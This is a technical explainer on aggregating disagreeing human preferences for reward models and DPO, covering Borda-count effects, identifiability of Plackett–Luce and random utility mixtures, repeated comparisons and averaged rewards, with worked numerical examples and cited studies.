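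Their experiment used Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They tested reward models on pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful response for 3.7% of prompts, one trained only on helpfulness did so for 52.4%, and one trained on both did so for 25.1%. They then trained a model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response, and ranked responses by a very low point in that distribution. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. Ranking this way penalizes responses that some raters would hate, so it deliberately changes the objective and doesn't recover the average score.

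A response's Borda count also depends on which responses it is compared with and how often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to DPO and gives an example with two equally large groups. The first group gives three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average reward. DPO also ranks it highest when the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, but ranks the first response highest at 4%, even with unlimited data.

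To see how often this could matter, they estimated how much each political group liked each answer option on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often the options appear as opponents could reorder them on 306 questions and could change the top option on 136. Respondents had picked one option from a list rather than comparing pairs, so these figures rest on an assumed model of choice. The figures still suggest that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples.

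### Why the average score is hard to recover

Suppose 30% of raters score A four points above B, and 70% score B one point above A. A's average advantage is 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. If each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model, A wins 98% of comparisons in the first group and 27% in the second, or 48% overall. The logistic curve is nearly flat at a gap of four, so making a strong preference stronger adds little to the win rate.

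A population in which everyone scores B 0.07 points above A would give the same 48%. If each rater compares the pair once, no algorithm can tell the two populations apart, although their average scores favor different items. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this kind of impossibility for raters who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues extend it to any continuous model of choice.

Repeated answers from the same rater can solve the problem. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) assumes that scores are bounded and that each rater's answers follow a Bradley–Terry model. It proves that the number of times a rater must compare the same pair on the same task grows only with log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two average scores. No method can do better in the worst case.

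One of their methods replaces a rater's estimated score gap, ln[W/(d − W)] for W wins in d comparisons, with H_W − H_{d−W}, where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. The new estimate stays finite when one item wins every time, and its bias shrinks exponentially as d grows. In the example above, the method still puts B ahead on average with four comparisons per rater, but puts A ahead with five. The margin at five is only 0.003, so the analyst would need a very large number of raters to detect it.

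Few datasets come close to this. Aiyer and Shao cite a release from LM Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers, with 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Users averaged fewer than three votes each, spread over different prompts. Their theorem also requires repeated answers to be independent, and a person who sees the same pair five times will probably remember their first answer.

### What pooled pairs leave out

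Suppose half of the raters rank the items ABC and the other half CBA. Every pair splits 50–50, as it would if all raters ranked at random, so an analyst who pools the pairs can't distinguish two opposed camps from raters with no preferences. The full rankings would reveal the two camps, because B always comes second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies a related ambiguity, in which a split vote may reflect lasting differences between raters or indifference that the forced choice hides.

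Correlated preferences cause the same problem even when raters don't fall into distinct groups. Suppose A, B and C are equally popular on average, and B and C are near copies, so a rater who likes one will like the other. Each pair still splits 50–50, but A comes first in about half of the rankings, and B and C in about a quarter each. With independent noise, each would come first in a third of the rankings.

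In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) analyze this case with Gaussian noise that can be correlated between items. They prove that for three or more items, infinitely many combinations of scores and correlations give the same win rates for every pair. Asking raters to pick the best item from every set of three determines both the scores and the correlations, up to a shift and a change of units. Correlations matter for personalization because they make a rater's past choices useful for predicting what they will like next.

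A ranking can be split into pairs without losing this information, as long as the analyst keeps track of which pairs came from the same ranking. The all-pairs loss doesn't use that link, because it depends only on the total wins for each pair. Fitting one Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings doesn't recover the groups either, since the model doesn't include them.

### Finding the groups

A mixture of Plackett–Luce models accounts for disagreement by assuming k groups of raters, each with its own weights. If group g makes up a share α(g) of raters, the probability of a ranking is the sum over groups of α(g) times the ranking's probability in that group. The model is identifiable if no other shares and weights give the same probabilities, apart from swapping the groups' labels. Without identifiability, an analyst can't be sure of finding the true groups even with unlimited data.

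Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that a mixture of k groups is not identifiable with 2k − 1 items or fewer, so a mixture of two groups is not identifiable with three items. Their construction gives an example in which B and C have weight 1 for every rater and only A's weight varies.

| | Smaller group | Larger group |
|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | 20% of raters, A has weight 0.5 | 80% of raters, A has weight 3 |
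| Population 2 | 30% of raters, A has weight 8 | 70% of raters, A has weight 1.33 |

In both populations, A comes first in 52% of rankings, second in 29.3% and last in 18.7%. B and C are interchangeable, so each of the six possible rankings has the same probability in the first population as in the second. Yet one rater in five dislikes A in the first population, and nobody does in the second. Complete rankings of these three items can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected.

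With four or more items, two groups are always identifiable. For more groups, the paper proves a weaker guarantee called generic identifiability, which allows exceptions only for a set of parameters with zero volume. It holds for k groups and m ≥ 6 items if k ≤ ⌊(m − 2)/2⌋!, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Slates of nine items can therefore separate up to six groups in almost all cases, although exceptions certainly exist with five or more groups.

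Zhao, Piech and Xia point to a study that ignored this limit by fitting four voting blocs to rankings of five candidates in an Irish election. Identifying four blocs requires at least eight candidates, so a different set of blocs might fit those votes equally well.

A follow-up paper, *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019), shows what raters must provide when they don't rank everything. The next table gives the results for two groups and a pool of at least four items, assuming the analyst covers every possible set of the stated size.

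| Data | Can it identify two groups? |
|---|---|
| Separate pairs | No |
| Best of three, or complete rankings of three | No |
| Top two of the whole pool, in order | No |
| Top two of the whole pool, plus separate pairs | Yes |
| Top three of the whole pool, in order | Yes |
| Complete rankings of four | Yes |
| Best of two, best of three and best of four | Yes |

Best-of-three answers are enough for Cherapanamjeri and colleagues because they assume a single population with correlated Gaussian noise, but they aren't enough here, where two groups each follow their own Plackett–Luce model. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) also proves that pairs cannot identify raters' hidden preferences and that rankings of three or more responses can, even incomplete ones. The example with B and C interchangeable shows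 that rankings of the same three items aren't enough in general, so this positive result must rely on further structure. The paper uses the result to build a version of DPO that sorts raters into types and trains a language model for each.

*Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models* (Zhao, Villamil and Xia, 2018) proves the same lower limit of 2k items for Gaussian and other symmetric noise. It also proves generic identifiability for noise that can take any value, symmetric or not, if there are at least six items and at least 4k − 2. On real rankings, mixtures of Gaussian models fitted better than a single model or a mixture of Plackett–Luce models, even after penalties for extra parameters.

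Their proof is useful for data collection because it does not require a full ranking. For two groups and six items, it uses only the joint results of three pairs that share no items, such as A against B, C against D and E against F, and the joint results from a second way of pairing the same items. A developer could therefore ask each rater for three separate comparisons, as long as the dataset records that they came from the same person. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that raters cannot be sorted into clusters if each anonymous rater gives only one comparison.

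All of these theorems concern a fixed list of items. A reward model's slates vary, so a developer would also need a network that generalizes each group's preferences from one prompt to another, and the theorems don't guarantee that it will learn them correctly.

### When one averaged score is enough

Many developers have to release one model to users they know nothing about, so they need a single reward. Shirali and colleagues argue that it should be the average over groups. A constant added to all of a group's scores doesn't affect its comparisons, so the comparisons can't determine it. Adding such a constant to one group's scores doesn't change the order of the averages, but it can change which response is best for the worst-off group. They prove that under mild conditions only weighted averages avoid this problem. Chidambaram and colleagues instead combine their models by minimizing the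 largest regret of any group. Regret is the difference between the best a group could have had and what it gets, so the constants cancel.

A Bradley–Terry fit can still rank items by average score when raters disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that an ordinary balanced fit does so if raters' deviations from the average are independent between items, have the same distribution for every item and meet a mild condition on the shape of that distribution. Differences in how carefully raters judge also do fairly little harm if the raters agree on the scores. If half of them follow a Bradley–Terry model with a gap of 2 between two items and half answer at random, the fitted gap falls to 0.8, but the better item still wins most comparisons.

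Shirali and colleagues tested the ordinary method with raters who wanted opposite things, and it still did well. They relabeled Anthropic's dialogue data using three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the pooled labels agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. A language model trained with DPO on the same labels agreed on 67.4%.

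They then had one rater of each type judge every pair, repeated this until all three agreed, and trained on the unanimous answers. Agreement with the average rose to 93.9% for the reward model and 71.7% for DPO. This works because the odds that a unanimous vote favors one answer are the product of each group's odds of favoring it. With two groups whose gaps are 4 and −1, the log-odds are 3, and dividing by the number of groups gives the average gap of 1.5. When raters shared the same preferences, this filter stretched the scores, and the same division corrected them. The developer must know each rater's type, though, and discard every split vote. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this kind must discard split votes to be consistent. Training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores uses all the data but takes more compute.

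A model that isn't identifiable can also be good enough for prediction. *Learning Mixtures of Random Utility Models with Features from Incomplete Preferences* (Zhao, Liu and Xia, 2020) gives the example of a carmaker that models how two buyers' choices depend on income, price and fuel economy. Two sets of coefficients predict the same choices, but one implies that richer buyers prefer cheaper cars and the other implies the opposite. Either set can forecast those buyers' choices between those cars, but a carmaker that uses the coefficients to decide whom to offer its expensive models could choose the wrong buyers.
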